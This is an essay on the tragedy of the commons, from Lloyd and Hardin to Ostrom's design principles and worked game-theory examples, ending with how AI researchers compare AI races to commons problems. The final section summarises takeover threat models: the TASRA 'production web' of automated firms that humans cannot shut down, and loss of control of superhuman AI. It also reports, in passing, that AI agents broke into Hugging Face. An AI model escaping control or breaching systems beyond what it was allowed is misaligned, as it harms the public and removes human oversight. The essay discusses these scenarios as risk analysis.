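# The tragedy of the commons and its use as a model for AI races

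## The overgrazed pasture: Lloyd's and Hardin's argument

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who share an unregulated resource will each take too much of it and ruin it for all, although none of them wants that. The English economist William Forster Lloyd sketched the argument in 1833, and the American ecologist Garrett Hardin named it in 1968. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that many communities avoid this outcome. The tragedy is a collective action problem, meaning that individually rational choices leave the whole group worse off. Writers on artificial intelligence now use both ideas to explain why companies and states might build AI faster than any of them thinks safe. Whether they are right depends on what the original argument assumes.

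### Lloyd's two fields

Lloyd taught political economy at Oxford. In lectures on population that he gave in 1832 and published the next year, he asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted", and why the common was so bare compared with the enclosed fields next to it. Simon Fairlie's history of enclosure in The Land (2009), a British magazine, reprints his answer. If a farmer's own field already holds as many cattle as it can feed, another animal eats grass that his other cattle would have eaten, and he gains nothing. On a common, the extra animal takes grass from everyone's cattle, so his own lose only a small part of what it eats.

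Lloyd thought that an enclosed field and a common each have a "point of saturation" beyond which a prudent man adds no more stock, but that on the common this point comes at a higher number of animals. If several fully stocked fields were opened to one another, the point would rise at once, even though the grass and the farmers had not changed.

Lloyd used the cattle to illustrate an argument about the birth rate. *The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) explains what he added to Thomas Malthus's argument that population would outrun the food supply because too few people could resist having children, whatever they foresaw. Lloyd saw no need to assume weak wills. If two people agree to work jointly and split the proceeds, each gets half of the gain from working harder and bears half of the loss from slacking, so his motive to work is half what it would be alone. With more partners, it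 shrinks in proportion. Lloyd reasoned that having one more child is like putting one more cow on the common, so sensible parents will go on having children. He therefore thought it foolhardy to preach "moral restraint", according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, and he turned the parable against Adam Smith's idea that self-interest serves the common good.

### Hardin's essay

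In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled drafting an address on overpopulation for a scientific meeting. He had started from Smith's position, assuming that self-serving decisions would add up to the best result for the population. After six revisions he was still dissatisfied, and he then noticed that he agreed with Lloyd.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) starts with the nuclear arms race. Hardin quotes J.B. Wiesner and H.F. York, who had concluded that both sides were gaining military power but losing security, and that looking only to science and technology would make matters worse. He takes from them the idea of a problem with no technical solution, meaning one that no advance in the natural sciences will solve unless people also change their values or morals. He thinks population growth is such a problem.

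Hardin next describes a pasture "open to all". War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries. Once they no longer do, each herder asks what he would gain from one more animal. The gain is nearly +1, since he keeps everything the animal sells for. The overgrazing harms all the herders, so his share of the loss is "only a fraction of -1". He adds the animal, and then another, and so does everybody else. Hardin writes that each man is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd ...".

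Hardin applies the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner finds that his share of the damage from his waste costs him less than cleaning it would. Hardin thinks private property "or something formally like it" deals with overgrazing, because a landowner can fence a pasture. That doesn't work for air pollution, because nobody can fence the air. Private property may even make pollution worse, since someone who owns a stretch of riverbank tends to feel entitled to muddy the water flowing past it. Hardin therefore wants laws against pollution, or taxes that make dumping waste more expensive than treating it.

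Hardin thinks that asking people to restrain themselves does more harm than good. If people are asked to have fewer children, those with a conscience will comply and those without one will not. If children take after their parents, by inheritance or upbringing, each generation will then hold fewer people who respond to such requests. Much later, in an entry for the economics encyclopedia Econlib, he gave a version of the argument that does not depend on children taking after their parents. In this version, one person who does not hold back profits at the expense of those who do. They see that they are losing, and some of them begin to take more as well.

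Hardin therefore recommends "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning coercion that a majority of the people affected have accepted. Nobody relies on appeals to responsibility to stop bank robbery. Parking meters and fines ration space in a town centre without forbidding anyone to park. People complain about compulsory taxes but still vote for them, because voluntary taxes would favour "the conscienceless".

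Hardin wanted to use coercion to limit the freedom to have children, which one of his subheadings calls intolerable. Banner describes the essay as an argument for population control along the lines of the one-child policy that China adopted a decade later, with only a few paragraphs on shared resources in general. Readers soon dropped the argument about population but kept using those paragraphs. By 1975 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman was reprinting the essay for law students as a lesson in why private property exists, and his introduction to it did not mention population. It is logically consistent to accept the herder's calculation and reject all the conclusions Hardin drew from it.

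### What the argument assumes

Taken apart from births, the mechanism has five premises.

1. Open access: anyone may use the pasture, and no rule limits how much.
2. A private gain: whoever adds an animal keeps all that it earns.
3. A shared cost: the damage falls on all the users, so the owner bears only a fraction of it.
4. Self-interested choice: each herder adds an animal whenever his own gain exceeds his own share of the damage.
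5. No enforceable agreement: the herders cannot bind one another to a limit.

Each of Hardin's remedies addresses one or more of these conditions. Dividing the land into private fields removes the first and third, appeals to conscience target the fourth, and mutual coercion supplies what is missing in the fifth. Hardin was vaguest about the first condition. As *Hardin's Myth of the Commons* points out, the 1968 essay defined a commons only by example, and in 1977 Hardin defined it as something "free for the taking of anyone who feels a need for it". That definition describes open access and leaves out common property, which a defined group owns and regulates and from which it can exclude outsiders.

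The five premises show that every herder will add an animal, but neither they nor Hardin's figures yet show that anyone ends up worse off, as a tragedy requires. In Hardin's figures, an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and causes 1 in overgrazing damage, which all the herders share. The group as a whole therefore loses nothing. If every herder adds one animal, each gains 1, bears a total of 1 in damage and ends up where he began.

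A tragedy requires greater damage. Suppose an owner still gains 1 from adding an animal, and n herders share the total harm, h, equally. The group loses if h is greater than 1. The owner still profits if his share of the harm, h/n, is less than 1, that is, if h is less than n. A tragedy therefore requires h to be between 1 and n.

If ten herders share a pasture, an added animal might bring its owner 1 unit of gain and do 3 units of damage, which all ten share equally. A herder who adds one animal bears 0.3 units of the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead, while his neighbours bear the other 2.7. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. If all ten herders add an animal, each still gains 1 but bears ten shares of 0.3, or 3 in total, and so loses 2.

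Adding the animal is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a herder whatever the others do. He is 0.7 better off for adding if the other nine hold back, and also if all nine add, since he then loses 2 instead of 2.7. The herders are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is dominant for each player, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

The tragedy occurs only when h is between 1 and n. Below 1, the extra animal does more good than harm, and nobody should want to stop it. Hardin's example is the early American frontier, where settlers killed as much game as they liked and the herds kept pace. He adds that the harm of an act can depend on how many animals there are. A plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue wasted little when bison were plentiful, but would appal people now that only a few thousand remain. Above n, each herder's share of the harm outweighs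 the gain, so even a completely selfish herder leaves the animal at home. People who invoke the tragedy tend to forget that raising the harm above this limit prevents it.

### A pasture with numbers

In that example each herder had a single choice and the harm per animal was fixed. In a slightly more detailed model, grass becomes scarcer as animals are added. Suppose that each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals on the pasture, after the cost of keeping it. Each animal is then worth 110 when there are 10 on the pasture, but only 1 when there are 119.

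A single owner would keep 60 animals, each worth 60, for the highest possible total of 3,600. If five herders share the pasture and start at that total, each has 12 animals worth 720 altogether. If one herder adds a thirteenth, every animal's value falls to 59, so his herd is worth 13 times 59, or 767, a gain of 47. His neighbours' 48 animals lose 1 each, a loss of 48. He adds the animal because he gains from it, even though the group as a whole loses 1.

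He and the others go on like this until nobody can gain by changing only his own herd. If the others keep Y animals between them, a herder with x animals earns x(120 − Y − x), which is largest when x is half of 120 − Y. When all five herders meet this condition, each has 20 animals and earns 400. A herder who added a twenty-first would earn 21 × 19, or 399. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

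| Herders | Animals in total | Worth of each animal | Worth of all the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 119 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

A selfish herder has no dominant strategy here, because the number of animals he does best to keep depends on how many he expects the others to keep. If his four neighbours keep 12 each, he does best with 36, and if they keep 20 each, he does best with 20. So the pasture is a collective action problem but not, strictly, a prisoner's dilemma.

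The herders also stop adding animals at some point. Hardin wrote of herds growing without limit, but Fairlie objects in The Land that a farmer who kept adding stock to failing grass would earn less and less on his investment and would do better to put his money elsewhere. The arithmetic supports Fairlie on this point, and Lloyd, whose common also had a point of saturation. Five herders waste a little under half of what the pasture could yield, and eleven waste more than two thirds. These losses are serious, but ruin in Hardin's sense requires either a very large number of users or something the table leaves out, such as permanent soil erosion.

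The proportion lost depends on the number of herders and would be the same with any other figure in place of 120. A loss of this size is at least believable. Walter Blith, a seventeenth-century writer on farming whom Banner quotes, valued a pasture held in common at three hundred pounds and an identical enclosed one beside it at nearly a thousand, which is close to the ratio for eleven herders. But Blith was campaigning for improvement, so he had a strong motive to exaggerate the difference.

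A small change turns the ten-herder example into an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Suppose the turf reseeds itself only in a year when nobody has added an animal, and that reseeding is worth 2 to each herder. If the other nine hold back, a herder who adds an animal gains 0.7 but loses 2, so he holds back as well. If even one of the others has added an animal, the reseeding is lost anyway, so he gains 0.7 by adding one too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which all the herders hold back and one in which they all add animals.

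Hardin's fallen angels seem to be playing something like an assurance game. They were content to hold back until they saw somebody else profiting, whereas a player with a dominant strategy to defect would not have held back at all. The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a herder who is certain that everyone else will keep to the limit still breaks it, so only a penalty or a reward will stop him. In an assurance game, he will keep to the limit if he is certain that the others will. *Uncommon Tragedy*, a socialist critique of Hardin, describes actual herding societies in these terms: their rules let each herder adapt to what he can expect of the others, and once the rules exist, the herders have an interest in maintaining them.

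### The missing adjective

Hardin eventually conceded much of this. In *New Scientist* in 1988 he wrote that his title should have been "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". Ten years later he called the omission of "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" in the essay, and said that he and Lloyd had been analysing only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. He held that a managed commons might work or fail, depending on the details, but that an unmanaged one was still certain to end in ruin once the resource was scarce. In the Econlib entry he cited English pastures that had survived through stinting, a customary limit on how many animals each herder could graze.

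The same entry includes evidence that fits the corrected title better than the original. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a fenced area of 390 square miles in northern Africa that was green, while the land outside the fence was stripped bare. Hardin credits private ownership for the difference. But the owners had also divided the land into five parts and grazed one each year, leaving each part fallow for four years. The photographs therefore compare managed with unmanaged pasture at least as much as private with shared pasture, and they were taken during a drought.

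Fairlie thinks Hardin's concession defeats the theory. If sound management can avert collapse, he argues, then no "remorseless logic" leads to ruin, and there is no general reason to prefer private property, least of all an unjust distribution of it. That seems right as an objection to Hardin's wording in 1968. But his arithmetic still holds, because it assumed from the start that nobody could set a limit. Hardin had always wanted somebody to set one, and mutual coercion is a form of management. He overlooked the possibility that herders might already have set limits themselves. Only evidence from real pastures and fisheries can show how often they had.

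## Ostrom's critique and her conditions for lasting commons

In the 1980s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University began listing case studies of shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. They soon had nearly 1,000, and later almost 5,000, written by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others who mostly had not read one another's work. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used a small selection of these to ask why some groups keep a shared resource going for centuries while others ruin it. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

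### Open access and common property

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and one person's use of it leaves less for others. *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the book's second chapter, separates the resource itself (a fishing ground) from the units people take from it (tons of fish). Two boats can share a fishing ground but cannot both land the same fish. By contrast, economists call a weather forecast a public good, because reading it does not use it up.

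The term covers bridges and mainframe computers as well as pastures, whoever owns them. A meadow can be open access, or it can be the common property of a group that regulates its use and keeps outsiders away. Hardin's pasture was open access, but the medieval European commons from which he took the word were mostly common property, with rules made by the villagers. Anderies and Janssen (2013), who worked with Ostrom and wrote a textbook about her ideas, think he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of Open-Access".

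Keeping outsiders away is not enough to protect a commons. The five herders in the earlier table were a closed group, and they still wasted almost half of what their pasture could yield. Ostrom warns that even a limited number of users can destroy a resource if each may take as much as they like.

### Models used as metaphors

*Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter, takes up three models that had shaped policy on natural resources: Hardin's pasture, the prisoner's dilemma, and the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that self-interested people will not work for a common benefit that they can enjoy without contributing, unless their group is quite small or somebody coerces them. He was less pessimistic than people who cite him tend to assume, because he left open whether medium-sized groups would cooperate and thought it depended on how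 noticeable each member's actions were.

Ostrom objected to writers using the models as metaphors, not to the models themselves. These writers noticed one or two similarities between a real fishery and a model, then assumed that everything else matched, including the assumption that the users cannot change the rules. The prisoners in the dilemma cannot change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but many fishermen and herders can change the rules they work under.

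Two camps drew opposite conclusions from the same models. William Ophuls wrote in 1973 that the case for a government with "major coercive powers" was overwhelming. Robert J. Smith wrote in 1981 that private property was "the only way" to avoid the tragedy. Ostrom points out that they cannot both be right, and that both assumed someone outside the group had to impose the remedy.

This mistake did damage in parts of Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalized forests that villages had owned and regulated for generations. Nationalization turned this common property into open access. Some of the new agencies could not hire enough foresters to enforce their regulations, and paid the ones they had so little that many took bribes.

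### The herder game with imperfect fines

Ostrom used a simple game to show what advocates of state control left out. Two herders share a meadow. If both restrain themselves, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Overgrazing is the dominant strategy, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now an agency fines overgrazers 2. If it never makes a mistake, the problem is solved, because a herder who overgrazes while his neighbour holds back gets 9 instead of 11, and restraint would have earned him 10. But suppose the agency judges each herder correctly only with probability p. An overgrazer then pays 2p on average. A herder who held back pays 2(1 − p) on average, because the agency sometimes fines the innocent. If his neighbour holds back, a herder compares

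- restraint: 10 − 2(1 − p)
- overgrazing: 11 − 2p

Restraint is better than overgrazing only if p is greater than 0.75, and the two are equal at 0.75. The threshold is the same whether or not the neighbour overgrazes, because a herder who holds back loses 1 either way.

When p is 0.7, restraint earns 9.4 and overgrazing 9.6 against a neighbour who holds back. Both herders therefore overgraze, and after fines each ends up with −1.4, which is worse than having no agency. A heavier fine can make up for poor information, but it also increases the losses of herders who are wrongly fined. With a fine of 10, restraint earns more than overgrazing whenever p is above 0.55, yet at p = 0.6 two herders who both hold back lose an average of 4 each in wrongful fines. If the agency is right only half the time, no fine will deter overgrazing.

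In another version, the herders write their own contract before they put animals on the meadow, and pay somebody to enforce it. The contract takes effect only if both accept it. Each earns 10 minus his share of the enforcement cost, so they will agree if that share is below 10. If they fail to agree, they are back at 0, the worst outcome in this version. Ostrom expected herders to do better than a distant official because they know what their meadow can feed and can see each other's animals.

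Ostrom's comparison slightly favors the contract, because her agency makes mistakes and her hired enforcer never does. She concedes that real herders may misjudge the meadow or fail to keep watch, and she calls the contract "no panacea". The games show that enforcement depends on good information, whoever enforces the rules. Finding out whether users have better information than officials takes fieldwork.

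### Törbel

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. Its farmers own their grainfields, gardens and hay meadows privately, but share the high summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation systems. On 1 February 1483 the villagers signed articles founding an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons.

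A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed during the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because all the cows went up to the herdsmen together, and somebody had to count them anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fined anyone who exceeded his quota and kept half of each fine. Netting reported that the rule was still in force more than four centuries later.

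The villagers vote on the statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss the rules. Families work on the paths and corrals and spread manure, usually in proportion to the number of cattle they own. Ostrom reports that the land has stayed productive for centuries. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, widespread celibacy and emigration also limited the number of people in Törbel who needed the land. Hardin worried above all about population, so the case does not completely refute him.

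Törbel's farmers used both private and common property for at least five centuries and chose between them according to the land. Netting thought common ownership suited land that yields little per acre, yields it unreliably, and needs a large area and many people. Törbel is not typical of every Swiss village, but about four fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory is under some form of common property. In later research on Switzerland, Haller and his co-authors also describe organizations of commoners that have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

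### Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, also had good rules, but they still failed. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long. The beach had room for two nets at a time and one side was better, so the fishers had worked out an elaborate rotation that gave every net a turn at the best place and hour. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about the order, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

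The rotation did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons inherited the share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited it and the other joined in building a new net, there would be 168 shares and each son would have one. The family's part of the catch would almost double while every other shareholder's fell by about 5 per cent, so the family had the same kind of incentive to add a net as the herder has to add a cow.

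The village had 32 registered nets in 1933, when the government passed a law limiting the number, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then drove up the price of fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Fishers petitioned for a limit, and in 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77. The cap held fairly well until the 1960s, when two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out of the rotation. After a brawl at sea, the police stayed for weeks to keep the new nets in the rotation. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, where 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net was used seven times a year.

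Ostrom stresses that the fishers knew what the extra nets would do. They could devise rules and follow them, but they could not enforce a limit once some of their neighbours could appeal to a politician.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared the long-lived cases and found that their specific rules differed a great deal. She therefore looked for more general features they shared and arrived at eight "design principles", the eighth of which applies only to larger systems.

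1. Clearly defined boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends, so people who hold back do not simply leave more for strangers.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Limits on time, place, equipment or quantity suit the particular resource, and they match what users must contribute. In the Spanish irrigation systems, farmers who receive the most water pay the highest fees.
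3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them, and they know best when a rule has stopped working.
4. Monitoring. The people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers rotate through assigned sites, so anyone who sneaks into a good spot meets the person whose turn it is.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first offence costs little and repeated offences cost more, so one lapse in a bad year does not turn a neighbour into an enemy.
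6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, hears farmers without lawyers and decides at once.
7. Recognition of the right to organize. The government does not overrule the users' own rules, as it did at Mawelle.
8. Nested organizations. Small groups handle local matters within larger ones. Farmers in Valencia run each canal separately, and the heads of seven canals meet to decide what to do when the river is low.

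Together, the principles make it safe to cooperate conditionally. A farmer will keep to the rules if most of the others do, and monitoring lets him see whether they do. He also has a selfish reason to keep watch, since he needs to know whether others are taking advantage of him. The situation then resembles an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma.

Records of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system much like Valencia's, suggest how well this could work. In 1443, about 1,000 farmers there had roughly 25 chances each to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The guards and farmers recorded about 200 thefts, or 0.8 per cent of those chances. They must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only 3.2 per cent. Most fines were a few pennies at most, too little by themselves to deter a farmer whose crop was dying. But he also risked his reputation, and the regular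 fines showed other farmers that the guards were watching.

### Testing the principles

Ostrom called the list speculative, and she derived it from the successes, so they would be expected to fit it. The failures are a better test. None of the failures in the book met more than three of the principles, and Mawelle met two. Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles provide stronger evidence. They met only two principles while their users were pumping too much water, and all eight after the users had negotiated limits. But one researcher selected and classified these few cases, so they cannot settle whether the principles make commons last.

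Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in a village. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) put people in groups of eight and gave each person 25 tokens a round. A token in a private investment always paid 5. A token in the shared investment paid 23 − 0.25X, where X was the group's total tokens in it. The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared investment. Self-interested players will together put in 64 and get about 40 per cent of the possible gain, the same share the pasture formula gives for eight herders.

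| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines the experimenters had introduced | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then use fines they had chosen to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Players who could neither talk nor fine one another did even worse than the prediction for selfish players. One discussion more than doubled the gain, although in theory talking should have made no difference because nobody could enforce a promise. When players could fine one another but not talk, the fines used up most of the gain they produced. The last row is weaker support for self-government than it looks, because only a few groups chose to have fines, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.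 A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk. Talking helped considerably more. The evidence for communication is therefore firmer than the evidence for fines, at least among people who meet in a laboratory for an hour or two.

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás published *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They examined 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles, explicitly or implicitly, and concluded that the field evidence supported them well. They also split three of the principles in two, separating, for example, boundaries around the users from boundaries around the resource, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. In some of the studies, researchers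 objected that rigid boundaries do not suit herders who must follow the rain. The review makes it much less likely that Ostrom's pattern was an accident of which cases she chose. It cannot show that a group which adopts the principles will succeed, since groups whose members already trust one another may find all the principles easier to adopt.

### Limits of scale

Ostrom chose her cases because they were favourable to self-organization. Each resource was renewable and lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended on it heavily for their income. These users could harm one another but could not seriously harm outsiders. She excluded pollution that mainly affects outsiders, and groups large enough to control a market price. She thought Hardin's model predicts well where users do not communicate, have little trust in one another and care mostly about the near future. Her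 examples were the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries.

*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom and four co-authors, explains why global commons such as the climate and biodiversity are harder to manage than local ones. With more participants, rules are harder to agree on and enforce. People from different cultures, and from rich and poor countries, have fewer shared interests and views to start from. Global resources also affect one another in more complicated ways than a village's forest and pasture do.

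Fast change is another difficulty. Alanya's fishers spent more than a decade adjusting their system by trial and error. If conditions change faster than people can learn, the lessons go out of date before anyone can use them.

In the herder game, each herder's veto protected him from a bad contract. States can also refuse to join a treaty, but when many states are involved, any government can hold out for special privileges before it signs, or stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. States have no authority over them comparable to a village, which can outvote or fine a stubborn farmer.

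Finally, there is only one global commons, so people cannot test different arrangements side by side or move elsewhere if one fails. Ostrom could compare Törbel with Mawelle because people had tried many arrangements in many places, and those who ruined a local pasture or fishery could sometimes move to another.

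## What AI researchers mean by the comparison

AI researchers who invoke the tragedy of the commons usually mean a global problem of the kind Ostrom thought hardest to manage. Some call the race to build AI a tragedy of the commons, while others call it a prisoner's dilemma or a collective action problem, and they rarely say what the shared resource is. In a separate line of research, experimenters apply the comparison literally by giving AI systems a resource to share and observing whether they exhaust it.

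### The race under three names

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presents the tragedy as a bad Nash equilibrium, alongside the prisoner's dilemma. He adds that people sometimes escape it by setting up quotas, punishments or prices, because they can talk to one another as well as decide how much to take. Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in which one discussion more than doubled the players' gains, support this explanation.

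That passage is about rational agents in general, not AI companies in particular. By 2026 Russell was describing the AI race in similar terms. In February he told the news agency AFP that each head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In a July interview quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both wanted to stop, but only if everyone else agreed to.

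Gardels calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and so does the host of The Trajectory's podcast with Russell, *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*. The label fits the company head who would lose his job by stopping alone, but Amodei and Hassabis, as Russell describes them, would stop if the others did, which makes theirs an assurance game. It is easy, though, to promise to stop on a condition that one does not expect to be met. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he regarded this as the best case.

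The phrase "tragedy of the commons" itself appears in *TASRA*, a June 2023 paper by Russell and Andrew Critch, his colleague at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Critch and Russell sort the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who would be accountable. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they call the harm "diffusion of responsibility" and compare it to a classic tragedy of the commons. In the other five types, an identifiable creator misjudged the harm, ignored it or intended it.

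Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were later able to reverse the damage. The crash resembles the overgrazed pasture only in that nobody in particular was to blame. In their account, no firm profited by passing a cost on to the others.

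Their fictional "production web" is a better match. Competing companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that automate fully can make deals faster and sell more cheaply. Those that keep human workers on principle fall behind and close, much as Hardin thought that people with a conscience would lose out to people without one. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they are all fast. Eventually a group of them, in mining, construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing, can supply everything they need from one another without human involvement.

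For years this makes most people better off. By the time they realize that the companies no longer serve human interests, everyone depends on the companies for basic needs and nobody can shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At each earlier step, a company, like the herder, keeps the gain from automating while everyone shares the harm. The story shows how this could happen, but gives no reason to think it likely. Critch and Russell want regulation like that for food. The US Food and Drug Administration has foods tested because diners can't taste a trace of lead in a meal.

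Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the Center for AI Safety mostly speak of collective action problems. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compare military competition to carbon emissions, where companies and individuals put their own profit and convenience first and together change the climate. They imagine a military leader who believes that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could be fatal for humanity, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They think a rational leader might accept the 10 percent risk.

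Whether the leader should build the weapons depends on numbers that Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out. Suppose that building them would cut his chance of defeat from 99 percent to 50. He would then accept 10 percentage points more risk of extinction for 49 points less risk of defeat, which makes sense only if he considers extinction less than about five times as bad as losing. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that people at war often see defeat as the end of everything, and such people might well build the weapons. If the enemy leader does the same, and the two programmes fail independently, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19 percent, and each side's odds of winning are even, as they might have been if neither had built anything.

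In a 2024 textbook, Hendrycks again explains AI races as Nash equilibria that could be improved on without making any player worse off. The answers to the review questions in its chapter *Game Theory* compare these races to pollution and climate change, where it is hard to make those who cause the harm pay for it.

### Looking for the pasture

None of these accounts identifies a resource that the racers use up. Ostrom calls what the herders share a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that one person's use leaves less for others. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* also stresses that AI collective action problems differ depending on whether the goods involved have these two properties. Chips and electricity are not common-pool resources, even though they run short, because their sellers can refuse anyone who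 doesn't pay. The more plausible candidates for a shared resource are less tangible.

One possible shared resource is a margin of safety, the amount of risk the world can bear. It meets the first half of the definition of a commons, that users are hard to exclude, because nobody can easily stop a developer from adding to the risk. If ten developers each take an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is almost 10 percent. But one developer's gamble doesn't use up anything another needs in order to gamble too, and ten developers can share the benefit of a safe world without leaving less safety for an eleventh. Safety in this sense is a public good, like a weather forecast, though a reckless developer still damages it.

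Public trust is closer to a shared pasture. An accident at one company can make people suspicious of all of them, and trust, like grass, recovers slowly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Gardels took it as a warning about the whole industry. However, customers can also tell companies apart, and a company that sells a reliable product adds to trust, whereas grazing uses up grass. If trust did run out, the AI companies would suffer first. The public might even be safer, since people who distrusted AI would probably vote to slow it down.

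Perhaps most writers think of the shared resource as time to prepare. Russell told his interviewer that the dangerous moment comes when the time left before AI escapes human control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it, and that most people he talks to believe that moment has already passed. Any developer who speeds up shortens the time left for everyone. Time differs from a pasture, though, because two safety teams can use the same month without getting in each other's way. A developer who brings the danger a month closer also doesn't gain the month that others lose, whereas a herder gets the grass his neighbours lose. And unlike the resources in Ostrom's cases, lost time isn't renewable.

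All three candidates look more like pollution, Hardin's other example. One developer's carelessness does not stop another from being careless, just as one car's exhaust does not stop anyone else from driving. AI researchers often use the air as their example too when they explain the tragedy itself. Bengio, in *When Maximizing Individual Interests Can Make Us All Lose*, uses greenhouse gases. In an AI textbook's section on *Social Impact*, 100 people can each drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 units of damage to the air, which all 100 people share, so the driver bears only 1. Walking is worth 1. Each person is better off driving, with 9 instead of 1, but if they all drive, they each end up with 10 minus 100, or −90.

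A catastrophe from AI, though, might not build up gradually the way exhaust fumes do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asks of each AI problem whether the result depends on one actor or on a combination of several. If 99 of the textbook's 100 people walk, they avoid 99 percent of the damage, but the care of 99 AI developers may achieve very little if the last one loses control of a sufficiently powerful system. Hendrycks and his co-authors make this point about dangerous biological tools, where the least cautious research group may determine the outcome for everybody. Such risks are more like a row of factories upstream from a city, any one of which could poison the whole water supply.

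The remedy depends on what AI risk is compared to. If it is like pollution, Hardin's remedy of dividing a commons among private owners would not help, because the risks from each owner's AI development would still reach everyone else.

### Rivals and bystanders

A herder wants to make money and does not care whether his neighbour makes more. A company or state in an AI race also wants to be ahead of its rivals. If only the lead matters, much of the racers' extra effort cancels out. When all ten herders in the earlier example added an animal, they at least had ten more animals to sell. Two evenly matched racers who both double their speed have the same chance of winning as before, and less time to check their work. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that in arms build-ups everybody advances, hardly anyone gains an advantage, and all are in more danger. Some of the effort may still do good,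 because a race could bring useful AI sooner, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes.

Competing for the lead also increases what a racer loses by holding back. A herder who held back while the other nine added an animal was only 0.7 units worse off than if he had joined them. A racer who holds back may lose everything, at least according to a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the comparison: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." A pact can also be harder to agree on, because a limit that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. A racer who hopes to overtake may refuse it even though it would make him safer.

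The second difference concerns people outside the race. In the ten-herder example, an extra animal earned its owner 1 unit and did 3 units of damage, all of it to the herders, so they had good reason to agree on a limit. Suppose instead that nine tenths of the damage falls on a village downstream. The herders together now gain 1 unit from each extra animal and bear only 0.3 units of damage. Even if they could make and enforce any agreement, they would agree to add the animal, and the village would lose 2.7 units. Ostrom left cases like this out of her study.

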